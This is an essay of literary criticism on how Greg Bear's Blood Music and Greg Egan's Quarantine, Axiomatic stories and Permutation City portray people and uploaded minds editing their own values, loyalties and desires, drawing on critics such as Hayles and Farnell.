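The transformation in *Blood Music* differs from self-editing, in which a person decides what to change and, at least at the start, judges the change by his own values. In Bear's novel, cells derived from one man change everybody else. Even Vergil doesn't edit himself, since he injected the cells to smuggle them out of a building and had no plan to let them change him. Bernard comes closest to choosing, but he doesn't set the terms. A defender of self-editing could therefore find the whole novel appalling and have no reason to change her mind.

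### Whose values rule afterwards

The noocytes often behave well by human standards. They treat Bernard with respect as one of their creators. Campbell recounts that when the Russians fire nuclear weapons at America, the noocytes keep the weapons from exploding, though by then America consists largely of noocytes, so they are protecting themselves. They also make an effort to comfort Suzy, even though she has no power over them.

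The cells are harsher inside a body. Hayles notes that antibodies kill any cell that resists commands from central control. Vergil, while still more or less human, insists that this is "not just a dictatorship" and that the cells effectively have more freedom than people do, because they vary so much. He is not a neutral observer, since the cells are already rebuilding his body. Variety also doesn't guarantee freedom, because a society with many kinds of members can still kill those who disobey.

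The antibodies suggest where the cells' values might come from. Vergil made the noocytes from his B lymphocytes, which normally produce antibodies against whatever does not belong in the body. The noocytes began with his DNA but not his mind, so they lacked his upbringing, friendships and conscience. The inheritance argument therefore applies to the people the noocytes absorb but not to the noocytes themselves.

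The noocytes also have a strong drive to expand, which Hayles compares to capitalism's constant need for new territory. This drive eventually causes a crisis. Sean Gogarty, a British physicist who visits Bernard, theorises that observers help to settle the laws of nature. In a passage quoted in Shand's *Blood Music by Greg Bear*, conscious beings "collaborate on" physical laws more than they discover them. Until now there has been too little consciousness on Earth for this to have a noticeable effect. With a billion trillion noocytes observing and theorising, the universe can no longer adapt, and the mass of thought is about to collapse like a dying star. The noocytes escape by shrinking until they disappear into the fabric of reality, taking the absorbed people with them.

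Hayles calls the theory a "weird-science blend" of quantum uncertainty and the idea that societies construct their own truths, and no accepted physics supports it. But it makes clear that the noocytes decide what happens. They leave the material world to solve a problem they created by multiplying, and none of the absorbed people had a reason of their own to leave. Gogarty jokes that the human population is too small to count. There are a billion trillion noocytes, roughly 200 billion for every person alive in 1985. Even if all of Bernard's motives survived intact, he would have very little influence on what the whole community did, so the world could stop reflecting his values even if they never drifted.

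### Bear's account

In the interview *Tech Flesh 2*, Thacker asked Bear, who had by then written several more novels, whether *Blood Music* was apocalyptic, transcendent or a warning. Bear said that some readers saw a horror novel and others a story of religious transcendence. He saw it as both, because he thought change was both scary and enlightening. He said the book grew out of his realisation that DNA is a self-organising system, a kind of neural network, and that he wanted to take that idea quickly to its ultimate conclusion.

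Bear also gave a reason to be less attached to the self that disappears. He thought a human mind consists of several layers of biological minds, and the conscious self mostly reacts to what the other layers have already done. It is useful as a social interface and sometimes as a critic, but it is often not in charge. He said that in *Blood Music* "most of us get voted out of office" when people have to face all these parts of themselves, as if in a democratic debate where the body also has a say.

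If Bear is right, absorption removes a conscious self that never had much power. But the layers of an ordinary mind developed together in one body and shared one life, without separate plans of their own, whereas the noocytes formed plans for North America after Vergil altered them. Antibodies that kill dissenters are also hard to reconcile with democratic debate. And even if the conscious self has little power, it is the part of Bernard that worries about his soul, so its removal matters to him.

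### Horror or hope

The first reviewers were more interested in whether the novel worked. Kirkus Reviews admired the original story but thought Bear's additions only diluted it. Dave Langford's July 1986 review, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Blood Music (novel)*, called the finale magnificent and compared it with Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End*. In Clarke's novel, alien Overlords prepare human children to join an Overmind that is already the sum of many races (Matthews, 2023, *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction*). Langford thought Bear did it better. The comparison makes Bear's ending look like an advance for the species, although what people join in his novel came out of Vergil rather than from the stars.

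Later readers disagreed more directly about what had happened to humanity. WNYC's *Blood Music* (2015), a radio reading of Bernard's conversations, introduced the noocytes as a killer virus that had wiped out most of North America. Campbell wrote that the inhabitants were not destroyed but taken up into a universal mystical consciousness. Martin Lewis, in a 2002 review that *Blood Music (novel)* also quotes, thought the novel charted the demise of humanity but was still optimistic, because the noocytes are "genuinely better than humans" and happy to share their future.

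Some of the disagreement comes from people reading different versions. Harris (2022) had just reread the 1983 story when he called it horror, and one of the best fictional examples of the grey goo threat, in which tiny self-copying machines consume everything, in *"Blood Music" by Greg Bear*. But readers of the novel disagree too. In a talk published by a transhumanist journal, Wrye Sententia (2007) quoted the critic Daniel Dinello, who said Bear had taken the horror of intelligent, self-replicating machines as far as "the termination of the natural world". She preferred to see the novel as an invitation to consider the change as a next step for the species, perhaps even a desirable one. In her reading, people would lose their individuality and their selves, but also their selfishness.

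Hayles explains the novel's hopefulness differently. She thinks Bear can present the change as good because he lets people keep their individuality and adds perfect communication and immortality. She finds this combination improbably ideal, and cites the critic Darko Suvin, who called the book a "naive fairytale" that caters to the wish that our loved ones not be dead. In her reading, the self of Western liberalism, which values its own autonomy, has shrunk to microscopic size but not entirely disappeared. If so, the ending is happy because the absorbed people still want roughly what people have always wanted, and get it. Sententia's hope, by contrast, depends on their losing part of what they were, including some of their old motives.

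## What do Egan's stories of brain implants show about choosing one's own values?

In the 1990s Greg Egan wrote several stories in which a brain implant changes something a character values but leaves nearly everything else about him the same, including his body, his memories and his ability to reason. Nobody scans or copies him, so if he ends up wanting strange things, uploading can't be the cause. The change in his motives is also easier to isolate than in *Blood Music*, where the people who are absorbed change in many ways at once.

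### Removing a restraint

The narrator of "Axiomatic" (1990), who calls himself Mark Carver, wants to kill the man who murdered his wife, Amy, but his belief that killing is wrong stops him. According to doc.surf's *axiomatic short story collection*, the shop he visits sells implants, or "mods", for psychedelic experiences and for changing a customer's personality, sexual orientation or religion. Carver orders a custom one that will suspend his moral convictions for three days. In the title, Egan compares such beliefs to the axioms of mathematics, which are assumed in a system and cannot be questioned from within it.

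Carver makes the change himself. He already wishes to kill, and the implant only removes the belief that held him back. The three-day limit looks like a sensible precaution, because his old values will then return and he can use them to judge what he has done.

In Egan's "Axiomatic," Carver uses a temporary implant that makes him believe human life has no worth, so that he can shoot the man who murdered his wife, Amy. But that belief can't apply to the murderer alone. If killing him doesn't matter, Amy's death doesn't matter either, so the implant also relieves Carver of his grief. After it wears off, he misses the certainty and goes back for a permanent version.

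This makes his approval harder to dismiss. If he approved only while the implant was working, the implant might be producing the approval. But he makes the second purchase after his old morality has returned, and he still remembers what it was like to be free of grief and doubt. A temporary edit can therefore change someone permanently, even if the device switches off as promised.

In "The Walk", another story in the same collection, an executioner offers his victim a mod that will make him accept the executioner's own philosophy, which should help him cope with dying, according to doc.surf's summary. This offer is less trustworthy because the executioner has an obvious interest in a victim who doesn't object. The victim might be sincerely grateful for his last few minutes, but that would not make the killing any more acceptable.

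### A mod that approves of itself

In Egan's *Quarantine* (1992), brain modifications called mods are ordinary consumer goods with brand names and prices. Tiny machines, sprayed into the nose, rewire the customer's neurons. One character's mother used to visit her severely brain-damaged daughter every month because she would have felt guilty staying away. By the time mods could remove that kind of guilt, she was too set in her ways to want one.

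Nick Stavrianos, a private investigator and former policeman, has no such reluctance. When he "primes" himself for work, a mod called P3 makes boredom, distraction and distress practically impossible. He was primed when his wife, Karen, died, so he felt nothing. He knew he would suffer badly as soon as he switched P3 off, so he stayed primed until he had installed another mod, which prevents him from grieving, lets him see and touch a hallucination of Karen, and makes him as happy as she did. The police wanted him to see grief counsellors instead, and he resigned.

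Nick chose this mod and wholeheartedly approves of it. But he explains that it is a complete package of beliefs, including the belief that having it is appropriate, so he cannot regret it. His approval is therefore no evidence that he chose well, because he would approve just as strongly if he had made a terrible mistake. When he made the choice, he could predict the grief but could not feel it, and he was deciding for a future self who would have felt it without the mod.

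Chung Po-kwai, a young physicist whom Nick later guards, raises a more general objection. Having noticed that he never feels hungry on duty, she can see the attraction, but asks where he draws the line between the drives he accepts as his own and those he treats as an imposition. If hunger can go, so can sex, grief, guilt and compassion. She says that someone who wants to set his own priorities must make sure there is "someone left to have priorities".

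Nick replies that everything changes who you are, including a meal. He says that hardly anybody works out a rational moral philosophy, that most people's values come from accidents beyond their control, and that he at least knows why he is happy. Po-kwai answers that values ordinarily change slowly and for good reasons. Nick adds that they also change for bad reasons, or for none.

He is right that ordinary values arise haphazardly. But a widower who grieves normally still has the feelings he needs to judge, a year later, whether he is grieving too much or too little. Nick has removed the feeling that would have counted against his decision. A defender of self-editing would need a way to keep such feelings available, perhaps a waiting period or a reversible change. Carver's return to the shop suggests that even these might not be enough.

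### Installing a goal

Nick does not choose his other important mod. While he is looking for Laura Andrews, a brain-damaged woman who has been taken from an institution, he breaks into a research company called BDI and its guards catch him. The company is part of an alliance known as the Ensemble. Killing him would leave its people with a corpse to hide and perhaps a police investigation to mislead, so they give him a loyalty mod instead, and he happily goes to work for them as a guard.

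Egan is unusually specific about what the mod alters. Its tiny machines have built the belief that the Ensemble matters more than anything else into Nick's brain, and have made the neurons involved physically incapable of further change. He hears no voices, feels no pain when he has disloyal thoughts, and gets no burst of pleasure when he thinks about the Ensemble. Nor does the mod persuade him with an argument. His memory and reason are intact. He supposes that the mod could have concealed itself, but that stopping him from wondering about his new feelings would have been hard without reducing him almost to an idiot.

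He knows exactly what has happened to him. He knows that a day earlier he would have wanted a technician to set him free, and he remembers how he would have reasoned, but he no longer wants to be freed. He thinks that tampering with people's brains against their will is generally abhorrent, but that something as vital as the Ensemble's security justifies it. He thinks the Ensemble is vital because of the mod, and although he sees that his reasoning is circular, this doesn't change his mind.

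Nick's approval is not quite complete. The hallucination of Karen mocks his new allegiance, and he can't imagine her approving of it. He stops summoning her and uses another mod to keep her out of his dreams. Later, missing her, he wonders whether he could give her a loyalty mod of her own. The imposed value has given him a reason to edit other parts of his mind that conflict with it. A person who had chosen a new value could easily develop the same reason.

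### How loyal people decide that their masters are impostors

At first Nick does whatever the organisation tells him. He has no idea what the Ensemble is for, and feels that his ignorance must be in its interest. After six months his superiors move him to a second laboratory, where one of the scientists, Lui Kiu-chung, quietly tells him that he has the same mod. Lui then visits him at home with an argument, which Nick completes for himself. It goes roughly like this:

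1. The mod makes them loyal to the Ensemble as a whole, and not to any particular person in it.
2. The Ensemble is an alliance of factions. The owner of BDI leads only a minority of it, and his company got to study Laura partly through accidents of national law. If the alliance broke up, loyalty to "the Ensemble" would not settle which part to follow.
3. Someone therefore has to judge which faction, if any, truly represents the Ensemble. Leaders who don't have the mod may confuse its purpose with their own interests. People who have it are physically incapable of disloyalty, so they are the only ones who can be trusted to judge.
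4. The mod is only an arrangement of neurons inside each person's skull. "The Ensemble", for Nick, just means whatever the mod makes him loyal to, so he can't be mistaken about what it is.
5. The organisation that calls itself the Ensemble may therefore be a sham, and loyalty to the true Ensemble may require working against it.

Nick can stay devoted to the Ensemble while rejecting its management. He compares this to the Reformation, when Protestants stayed devoted to God but rejected the Church that claimed to speak for him. The people who reason as Nick does call themselves the Canon.

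The argument has at least two weak points. In step three, Lui infers that people with the mod are good judges of the Ensemble's interests because they cannot want to betray it, but a perfectly loyal person can still have poor judgment. Step four seems to fix this, because if the true Ensemble is whatever Nick honestly believes it to be, he cannot be wrong about it. But then it is unclear what he is serving, apart from an idea in his own head. Nick calls the reasoning circular and close to inane, yet he accepts it and finds that he is grinning at Lui.

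His relief suggests why a poor argument works so well on him. The mod has fixed how much he cares about the Ensemble, but it hasn't made him enjoy taking orders, and most of his old character is still there. Any interpretation that lets him be loyal without being a slave therefore appeals strongly to him. But he knows that he can't redefine the Ensemble at will, and can serve only what he sincerely believes the Ensemble to be. This is why the Canon's members risk meeting in person. Each needs to see that others with the same mod have really come to think this way.

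### One goal, several readings

Every member of the Canon has a different idea of the true Ensemble. Six of them meet and discuss a plan for Nick to steal the specifications of another mod, which the researchers have copied from Laura's brain. In the novel's invented physics, this mod lets a person choose which of many quantum possibilities becomes real, and so walk through locked doors. Several of the six describe what they hope will follow.

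| Member | What loyalty to the true Ensemble requires |
|---|---|
| Yuen Lo-ching, mathematician | Tearing down the false Ensemble |
| Li Siu-wai, medical imaging technician | Setting up an independent organisation and, if possible, ignoring the old one |
| Chan Kwok-hung, physicist | Keeping the old organisation intact and improving it every year, though it will never reach the ideal |
| Nick | Exploring Laura's strange ability, by whatever means |
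| Lui | Making sure that everyone is satisfied |

These aims conflict, but the theft would serve all of them. Nick notices that each speaker has to present a fiercely personal vision and still arrive at the agreed plan. An outsider watching only the group's actions would think its members shared a single goal until after the theft, when they had to decide what to do with the stolen mod.

Nick soon changes his own view of what the Ensemble is again. Po-kwai, who is testing the mod, lets slip that its name is *Ensemble*, and Nick, delighted, concludes that the mod is the true Ensemble. He has learned only that the mod and the organisation share a name. But the device in his head attached his devotion to that name and left its meaning largely unspecified, so he can become devoted to a second thing with the same name.

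The designers could presumably have left less room for Lui's argument by making Nick want to obey one particular manager, though the manager might die or change jobs, and Nick might still ask what she would really have wanted. The company wanted servants who could use their judgement, and such servants can also use it to work out whom they are serving. Lui thinks the leaders have too much confidence in the loyalty mod, or too little respect for it. They even promote Nick to a more sensitive post, apparently because he has it.

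Nick reports no weakening of his loyalty mod, and he still can't wish to be free of it. The novel's physics complicates this evidence slightly, because Po-kwai's experiments have already made P3 fail once by the time Lui makes his case. A reader might suspect that the loyalty mod has weakened too. But Lui's argument would work the same way in a world with ordinary physics.

### What Lui wants

Just before the theft, Lui gives Nick a sealed black box and asks him to make its light come on, supposedly as practice. Nick soon gets Lui to admit that the box contains a computer guessing at the factors of an enormous number. A systematic search for them would take longer than the age of the universe, but with Nick's borrowed power over chance, the computer can guess correctly in a few hours. Someone will pay Lui a million dollars for the answer, because numbers like this protect secret codes.

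Nick is briefly scandalised by Lui's opportunism, then finds it refreshing and bargains his own share up from thirty per cent to half. He decides that Lui has twisted his chains into a shape that makes them almost irrelevant, and that Lui's original personality may be nearly restored. Nick is guessing, since Lui never says that he has stopped caring about the Ensemble, and claims that the Canon needs the money.

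If Nick is right, Lui's ordinary human greed has survived a direct attempt to put another motive above it, because Lui reinterpreted the new motive until the two no longer conflicted. That would support the inheritance argument. But the Canon's other members have the same implant and also started with human motives, and most of them have become what Nick calls fanatics. Nick envies Lui but says he doesn't want the same freedom for himself.

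### Choosing with no preference to choose by

Carver wanted revenge before he visited the shop, and Nick wanted to avoid grief before he installed the mod that prevents it. Even the loyalty mod served a purpose its makers already had. In "Reasons to Be Cheerful" (1997), Egan removes any such prior aim. As a boy, the narrator has a brain tumour that makes him constantly happy. The treatment kills the tumour but also destroys his ability to take pleasure in anything, and he lives that way for the next eighteen years.

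Doctors then fill the damaged part of his brain with a prosthesis, an artificial network based on data from the brains of four thousand other people. At first he enjoys every piece of music he hears, because somebody among the four thousand enjoyed it, and he has no favourites. The doctors then give him control of the settings, and he has to decide for himself how much pleasure each kind of thing will give him.

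Most people who want to change their tastes have some other taste to guide them. A man who is bored by opera might want to enjoy it because he loves someone who does. The narrator can't rely on his pleasures in this way, because they are what he is setting. If he turns up his enjoyment of Bach, he will enjoy Bach and be glad that he did, but he would have been equally glad of the opposite choice. He can't judge whether he chose correctly by how satisfied he is afterward, and it isn't obvious that any choice would have been incorrect.

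He still has his memories, knows what other people tend to like, and has some idea of what a normal life looks like, so he can choose tastes that will help him live among others. This rules out some settings but leaves a great many open. He keeps the prosthesis and learns to live with choices he knows could have been different.

The narrator's freedom also has a limit he did not set. He can learn to enjoy only what at least one of the four thousand enjoyed, so even an arbitrary choice leaves him with recognisably human tastes. His doctors built the network that way because they were trying to repair a man and had only human brains to copy.

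## How do the uploads of Permutation City edit their own wants?

The narrator of "Reasons to Be Cheerful" can adjust only a small part of his brain, within limits that his doctors built in. The uploads in Egan's earlier novel *Permutation City* (1994), called Copies, have no such limits. They can edit any part of their minds, including whatever makes them want to edit. Most do so cautiously, but one, who calls himself Peer, edits himself so often that he stops believing he is a single person.

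### Why Copies run slowly

To make a Copy, technicians scan a person's body and build a computer model from the scan. The model's neurons follow rules that researchers have worked out from real neurons, without simulating the molecules inside them. The rest of the body is modelled more roughly. For example, approximate rules about saliva produce the taste of toast, and a Copy can choose not to need the toilet. Maria Deluca, a programmer who prefers simulations with their own consistent physics, calls Copies a cheat and a mess, although she would rather become one than die.

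In the middle of the twenty-first century, when the story begins, even the richest Copies run seventeen times slower than a living brain. More money can't speed them up, because the parts of a brain constantly need each other's results. If a Copy were divided among hundreds of computers, sending data between them would take more time than the extra processors saved. Poorer Copies share processors with other customers and run thirty, sixty or more times slower than a living brain. They stop altogether if somebody outbids them. Peer loses ten hours this way when a weather-control project buys up the available computing power.

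Krieger and colleagues expected uploads to be much faster than people, but Egan's Copies are slower, and this affects what they can reasonably want. If a woman visits her uploaded great-grandfather for what he experiences as an afternoon, she loses half a week, so most relatives send recordings. A dead company director can still attend a board meeting twice a year, but a Copy who needs a salary is too slow to earn one. He will be miserable if he still wants his old job and friends, but he can get software that changes what he wants.

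Some wants change without any editing. In the prologue, Paul Durham has made five Copies of himself for experiments on minds and time. The first four shut themselves down within fifteen minutes of waking, by their own clocks. The fifth finds that his determination has gone too, and works out why. While preparing for the scan, he had secretly taken comfort from knowing that one version of him would stay in the flesh with nothing to fear. The scan reproduced his resolve accurately, but that comfort was no use to the version who woke up inside the computer. Even a perfect copy can immediately lose a want that depended on being the person outside.

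The figures in the prologue fit this explanation. Nearly all Copies come from people who were very old or dying, and about fifteen per cent of Copies decide soon after waking that they can't live this way. Copies of young, healthy people know that they still have a living body elsewhere, and so far every one of them has shut itself down.

### What a Copy can change

A Copy can alter his surroundings, body, senses, memories, moods and desires. Thomas Riemann, a rich German banker, has young joints and arteries but keeps his eighty-five-year-old face because a new one would feel like a mask. Peer has a menu of states of mind. He saved some of them from moments he enjoyed, and others are synthetic. When he can't concentrate, he chooses the one called "clarity". His exoself, a program outside his conscious mind, does much of this work and can adjust any part of the model of his brain and body.

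Peer first appears climbing down a skyscraper that has no top and whose bottom he can never reach. Before starting, he removed any desire for food, drink, sleep, sex, company or a change of scenery, and set his exoself to keep these desires from coming back. He also gave himself false memories of having climbed for ever. The descent is the purest joy he can imagine. When Kate, his lover and another Copy, interrupts him, he learns that he has been there for seven minutes.

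Few Copies live like Peer, even though they have the power to rewrite themselves. Durham's Copy has heard rumours that even the very rich prefer ordinary surroundings, because they want to feel continuous with the people they remember being. Peer had a reason to rewrite himself that the rich lacked.

### How David Hawthorne became Peer

Peer was once David Hawthorne, a marketing executive who died in a sixty-metre fall while rock climbing. His last scan was four years old, so the Copy who woke from it did not know why he had been climbing without modern safety equipment, or whether he had meant to fall. Hawthorne had expected to become a Copy much later, when he was rich. Within a week of outside time he had gone from a luxurious virtual flat to a disembodied state in which he could only watch display screens. He was preparing to shut himself down when Kate called to welcome him on behalf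 of a committee of poor Copies.

Kate showed Hawthorne how thousands of slow Copies lived. They met in clubs where everyone ran at the speed of the slowest person present, and on a good night the band and the audience merged for a while into a single organism. She also introduced him to the interactive plays of Daniel Lebesgue, one of which, *Solipsist Nation*, gave its name to a philosophy. Solipsism is the view that only one's own mind certainly exists, but being Solipsist Nation usually meant only that one stopped deferring to the outside world and lived on one's own terms. Lebesgue wanted to take whatever people might revere as quintessentially human and "grind it into dust". In one of the plays, Hawthorne played a reluctant Copy who can't stop following events outside and ends up turning into an entire society.

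After three weeks of his own time, during which almost four years passed outside, Hawthorne caught up with the news and began to cry. He told Kate that flesh and blood, solid ground and real sunlight were still what mattered to him, and that everything in the virtual world was beautiful fiction, including the two of them. She offered him a program that would find and remove his misgivings about turning his back on the world. It would adjust the strengths of the connections between his simulated neurons, test the result on a stripped-down version of his brain, and discard that version. It would repeat this a few billion times, until it found the smallest change that had the desired effect.

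The program was meant to remove Hawthorne's conviction that nothing in the virtual world really mattered. He called it a "do-it-yourself lobotomy" and asked whether he would be annihilating himself. Kate replied that he would change only as much as he had to, and would still call himself David Hawthorne. They argued for hours about whether accepting his situation naturally was any different from imposing acceptance on himself. When he finally agreed, he still held the conviction, so the decision felt like one more piece of inconsequential fiction and he found it easy to press the button.

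Kate was wrong about the name, because Peer felt compelled to pick a new one afterwards. Egan also casts doubt on her promise of a minimal change. Peer suspects that the program could turn him into a radical follower of Solipsist Nation with a few bold cuts, whereas a more moderate result might have required distorting far more of his personality. "Smallest" presumably refers to changes in the connections between neurons. A change that is small by this measure can still transform somebody's life if it removes an attachment that many other parts of that life depended on.

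After Peer lost his loyalty to the outside world, he made a long series of further changes, removing any part of his personality that offended him. He has probably lost forever some petty jealousies, vanities and pointless obsessions, along with a tendency to irrational guilt and depression. Other traits come and go. Within a few days he can be a bodiless student of Sumerian archaeology, a lover of enormous meals and a disciplined practitioner of karate. Some of his values, emotional responses and tastes have survived, as has his will to live.

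Peer tells Kate, "I am not human," and pulls out his own heart, which goes on beating in his hand. He thinks human rights are for people who want to play at being human. But at this stage he still limits what he will change about himself. He dislikes the lack of dignity in one of Kate's plans, and when she points out that he could choose not to care, he refuses. He says that he still has a core personality and that "equanimity is death". On the skyscraper he had removed his distractions for a single activity, and his goals and desires came back when he left.

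Peer has asked himself whether David Hawthorne got the immortality he paid for or died along the way. He found no answer. He could say only that someone existed who knew, or believed, that he had once been Hawthorne, and he made "the conscious decision" to let that be enough. Elsewhere in the novel, this phrase seems to mean an edit to one's own mind. For example, Kate has made a conscious decision not to want an audience for her art. If the phrase means the same here, Peer installed his own peace of mind about having survived, and that peace of mind is no better as evidence than Nick Stavrianos's approval of his anti-grief mod in *Quarantine*.

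### A refuge with no outside

Kate plans to leave the public computer networks, where politicians or higher bidders could cut her off. Durham is selling the richest Copies places in a virtual city that he says will last for ever. Kate knows the city's architect, Malcolm Carter, who will hide her and Peer among its redundant calculations for a modest fee. Each will leave one version behind and send another into the city.

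Durham bases his promise on what readers call the dust theory. In his experiments, as he remembers them, his Copy counts to ten while a computer works out the moments of his experience in reverse order, then in random order, and later using machines all over the world. The Copy notices no difference. Durham concludes that the pattern of its moments holds a mind together, whatever order a computer produces them in. If so, any large enough scatter of random events, the "dust", must contain the patterns of whole minds and worlds, each of which seems orderly from inside. Durham plans to start the city on ordinary computers as a world that keeps growing by its own rules. When the computers stop, he expects the pattern to carry on in the dust.

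Durham himself gives readers a reason to doubt his theory when he tells a client that he spent ten years in a mental institution and that his beliefs came from his illness. His logic also has a gap. In a 1998 review, also titled *Permutation City*, Shalizi pointed out that if the theory is true, the city already exists whatever Durham does. Shalizi still needed about half a day to argue himself out of the theory.

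In the novel the plan works, and Peer now has unlimited time and computing power, with nothing to fear from markets or governments. As a stowaway he can watch the Elysians, the city's legitimate inhabitants, but he can't touch or speak to them, so nobody except Kate can want anything from him. Hawthorne's first edit served to reconcile him to circumstances he couldn't change, but in the city, Peer's circumstances no longer give him a reason to want one thing more than another.

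### The table legs

Peer lets his exoself choose what he wants. At random intervals it imposes a new vocation on him and makes him passionate about it. In a passage that horrified Eliezer Yudkowsky, who quoted it in his essay *Complex Novelty*, Peer is making table legs. He has finished 162,329 and stored them in a warehouse next to his workshop. He can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand, although he knows his exoself will probably give him a different passion before he gets there.

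Before woodwork, Peer read all the higher mathematics in the central library and added several important results to group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, untroubled that no Elysian mathematician would ever see them. Before that, he wrote more than three hundred comic operas in three languages and staged most of them with puppets. Before the operas, he studied the human brain for sixty-seven years, until he understood consciousness to his own satisfaction.

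Peer's exoself picks his vocations at random, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, so his turn to carpentry need not be a decline or a sign that he has used up science and art. His next vocation might be harder than group theory. None of his known vocations is alien. People carve wood, write operas and prove theorems, and some give their lives to it. Peer differs from them in how he comes to care about these pursuits. A human woodworker usually takes up the craft for a reason he already had, such as admiration for an uncle or a dining room that needs furniture, while Peer takes it up because the exoself happened to select it.

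This also gives Peer an unusual reply to Vinge's worry about the tape loop, which is that a loop is a problem only for someone who can get bored. Peer doesn't grow, and doesn't need to, because his exoself can make the next table leg as absorbing as the first. Vinge might still object that Peer, though happy, has become a loop and is no longer much of a person.

By his own account, Peer has gained a great deal. Each of his pursuits was completely engrossing and satisfying while it lasted, and he has been free for centuries or longer from the depression in which Hawthorne nearly killed himself. His losses are harder to find because he seldom describes them as losses. One is his interest in the Elysians. He has also chosen to have no patience with nostalgia, so he no longer has the feeling that would make him count what he has lost.

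Near the end, Peer gives up the belief that he is a single person, which had once mattered to him more than any hobby. Before he agreed to send a version of himself into the city, he had believed that however much he changed, one person always took responsibility and dealt with the consequences. The thought of losing that unity made him dizzy with fear. *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell 2000, in *Science Fiction Studies*) quotes late passages in which Peer describes himself as an "endless series of people" connected only by the faintest thread of memory. He asks why he should go on pretending that one real person has endured through so many arbitrary changes. He then sets out to build a Solipsist Nation from the fragments of himself, much like the Copy in Lebesgue's play who became a whole society.

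### Kate, who keeps one aim

Kate has the same tools as Peer and shares his philosophy. When she ran the program that changed Hawthorne on her own mind, it found nothing to alter, because she had wanted this life before she left her body. But she treats danger differently. After the ten-hour stoppage, Peer tells her it makes no difference how slowly they run. He says manufacturers could run each Copy for a single moment on every new machine, as a sort of blessing, and the Copies would never notice the gaps.

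Peer may be right that they wouldn't notice. But Kate worries that the machines will one day stop running them at all, and Peer's calm doesn't make that less likely. She tells him that she doesn't want "some cheap illusion of immortality", and looks for better protection. Peer has edited himself to be indifferent to a real threat, and a version of him reaches safety only because Kate hasn't done the same.

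Peer follows Kate only partly for philosophical reasons. He realises that knowing he had let her go without him would drive him mad, and he can't tell whether this is greed, affection, jealousy or loyalty. He has deleted many petty jealousies, but he leaves this feeling in place, and at least here, an ordinary human attachment decides his most important choice.

Kate's own aim may not last. Peer asks her whether the city's safety will really satisfy her, or whether she intends to make a conscious decision to be satisfied. She says she doesn't know yet.

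### Thomas, who keeps his guilt

Thomas Riemann can afford any edit he likes. He changes his mood with drinks because he finds the control panel that does the same job too technical. After Durham visits to offer him a place in the city, Riemann pours himself a mixture of Confidence and Optimism. He is trying to decide whether to have Durham sent for psychiatric treatment, and he sees that a confident, optimistic person would make the call at once. If he keeps drinking, nothing Durham said will trouble him, but he hasn't yet drunk enough to be sure that he wants this.

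Thomas has noticed that choosing his mood also determines his decision, and he pours the rest of the drink on the carpet. Peer asks himself whether he really wants to live as two separate versions, presses "clarity", and then says yes. The setting's name suggests that it only helps him see what he already wanted, but he can't check this because he is still in that state when he judges it.

Thomas's caution does him little good. Sixty-five years earlier, he killed a woman called Anna, and nobody found out. He tells himself that the killer is dead, since he watched the cremation of his original body, but he doesn't believe it. According to Farnell, his second version, in the city, relives the murder again and again and cuts a mark into his skin each time, although the skin always heals. Nothing can persuade this Thomas, whose scar has become the only mark of his identity, to see himself as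 the innocent "software child" of a dead man.

Software that can remove irrational guilt from Peer could presumably remove Thomas's too, if he were willing. He seems to regard his guilt as the truth about himself and its removal as an escape he doesn't deserve. The inheritance argument holds in his case, because a human motive survives death, copying and centuries of virtual life, but it makes that life a hell. Peer's contentment may be disturbing, but Thomas shows that a mind can also suffer appallingly because it refuses to drift.

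The person who chooses the punishment also doesn't have to endure it. The novelist Jo Walton, in Reactor's *To trace impunity* (2008), calls Thomas the guilty banker "who sends his cloned self to hell". Durham did something similar to his fifth Copy. Before waking him, he secretly disabled the Copy's means of shutting himself down and left a note expressing confidence in his dignity. The Copy reflects that he could never have done this to anyone else. People in this novel treat their other selves in ways they would think monstrous if done to strangers, and self-editing may depend on the same willingness.

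### Durham, and where death begins

The city doesn't last. It contains a simulated planet where swarms of insect-like creatures have evolved from microbes that Maria designed. When the creatures find an explanation of their world that needs no creators, the rules that support the city begin to fail. A Copy of Maria can escape into a new universe, but Durham has had enough. In the speech that Farnell quotes, he says he has been through twenty-five lives and wants just one, with one history, even if it has to end.

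Then he rebuilds himself into someone who can go on. Maria wonders how much of the man she knew is left. He may have given himself more-than-human resilience, or he may have died in silence and left behind a "software child" with his memories. She asks where the line is between radical self-transformation and death, and Egan leaves the question unanswered.

Durham edited away his wish to die, and the size of that change can't settle whether he is still the same man. Surgeons had already altered his brain once, to cure his delusions, and nobody in the novel thinks that he died then. A suicidal patient who recovers with the help of medicine also goes from wanting death to wanting life, and his friends can say they have got him back because his old attachments return with his health. But Durham's wish to die was a conclusion he had drawn from his whole life, and he gave reasons for it. If the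 edit removed those reasons as well as the wish, Maria has lost somebody whose view of things mattered. But nobody forced the edit on him, so while he still wanted to die, he must also have wanted to lose that wish, strongly enough to act on it.

Earlier in the novel, Maria's mother, Francesca, was dying of cancer and refused a scan. Francesca said that whether a Copy is the same person as the original is a matter of semantics, and that her own sense of her boundaries didn't include a Copy. Maria answered that this was as stupid as killing yourself at twenty because you can't picture yourself at fifty. If Francesca was right, each person draws their own line between change and death. That works tolerably well for people who can't edit their sense of where they end. But a Copy can redraw the line after crossing it, and Peer probably did so when he decided that a thread of memory was enough.

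### Has Peer abandoned the human?

Farnell thinks that Peer may well cross the line into death. In his reading, Peer throws away his humanity, along with the unity that made him somebody, rather than extending or questioning what it is to be human, and becomes simply non-human. Farnell also sees moral failings in Solipsist Nation, which he considers an escape from moral concerns and from the responsibilities of having a body, and in Peer's life among his own fragments, which he considers narcissistic. Drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Grosz, he suggests that people get a coherent identity partly from being objects for others, so a mind with no others around it cannot establish who it is.

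Other people seem to keep a person's wants stable. Friends, colleagues and rivals remind an ordinary person of who he was last year, and would object if he gave up everything to make table legs. When Peer makes his early changes, Kate is still nearby and argues with him. Once he is alone with his exoself, nothing outside him holds him to his earlier wants.

The moral charge against Peer is weaker, because it is hard to say whom he has let down. Hawthorne's friends and relations had already sent their farewells, and he was running too slowly to work. As a stowaway, he slows the city negligibly. He is happy, and he asks nobody else to live as he does. Few people would accuse a retired man of abandoning humanity because he enjoyed spending his days in a shed making table legs.

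Farnell also groups Peer with Thomas and Durham as characters who finally embrace the finite, and concludes that for all three the only real choice is the death that immortality has denied them. This fits Durham's speech, but it doesn't fit Peer very well, because he never asks to die. He gives up the idea that he has been the same person throughout, and continues living.

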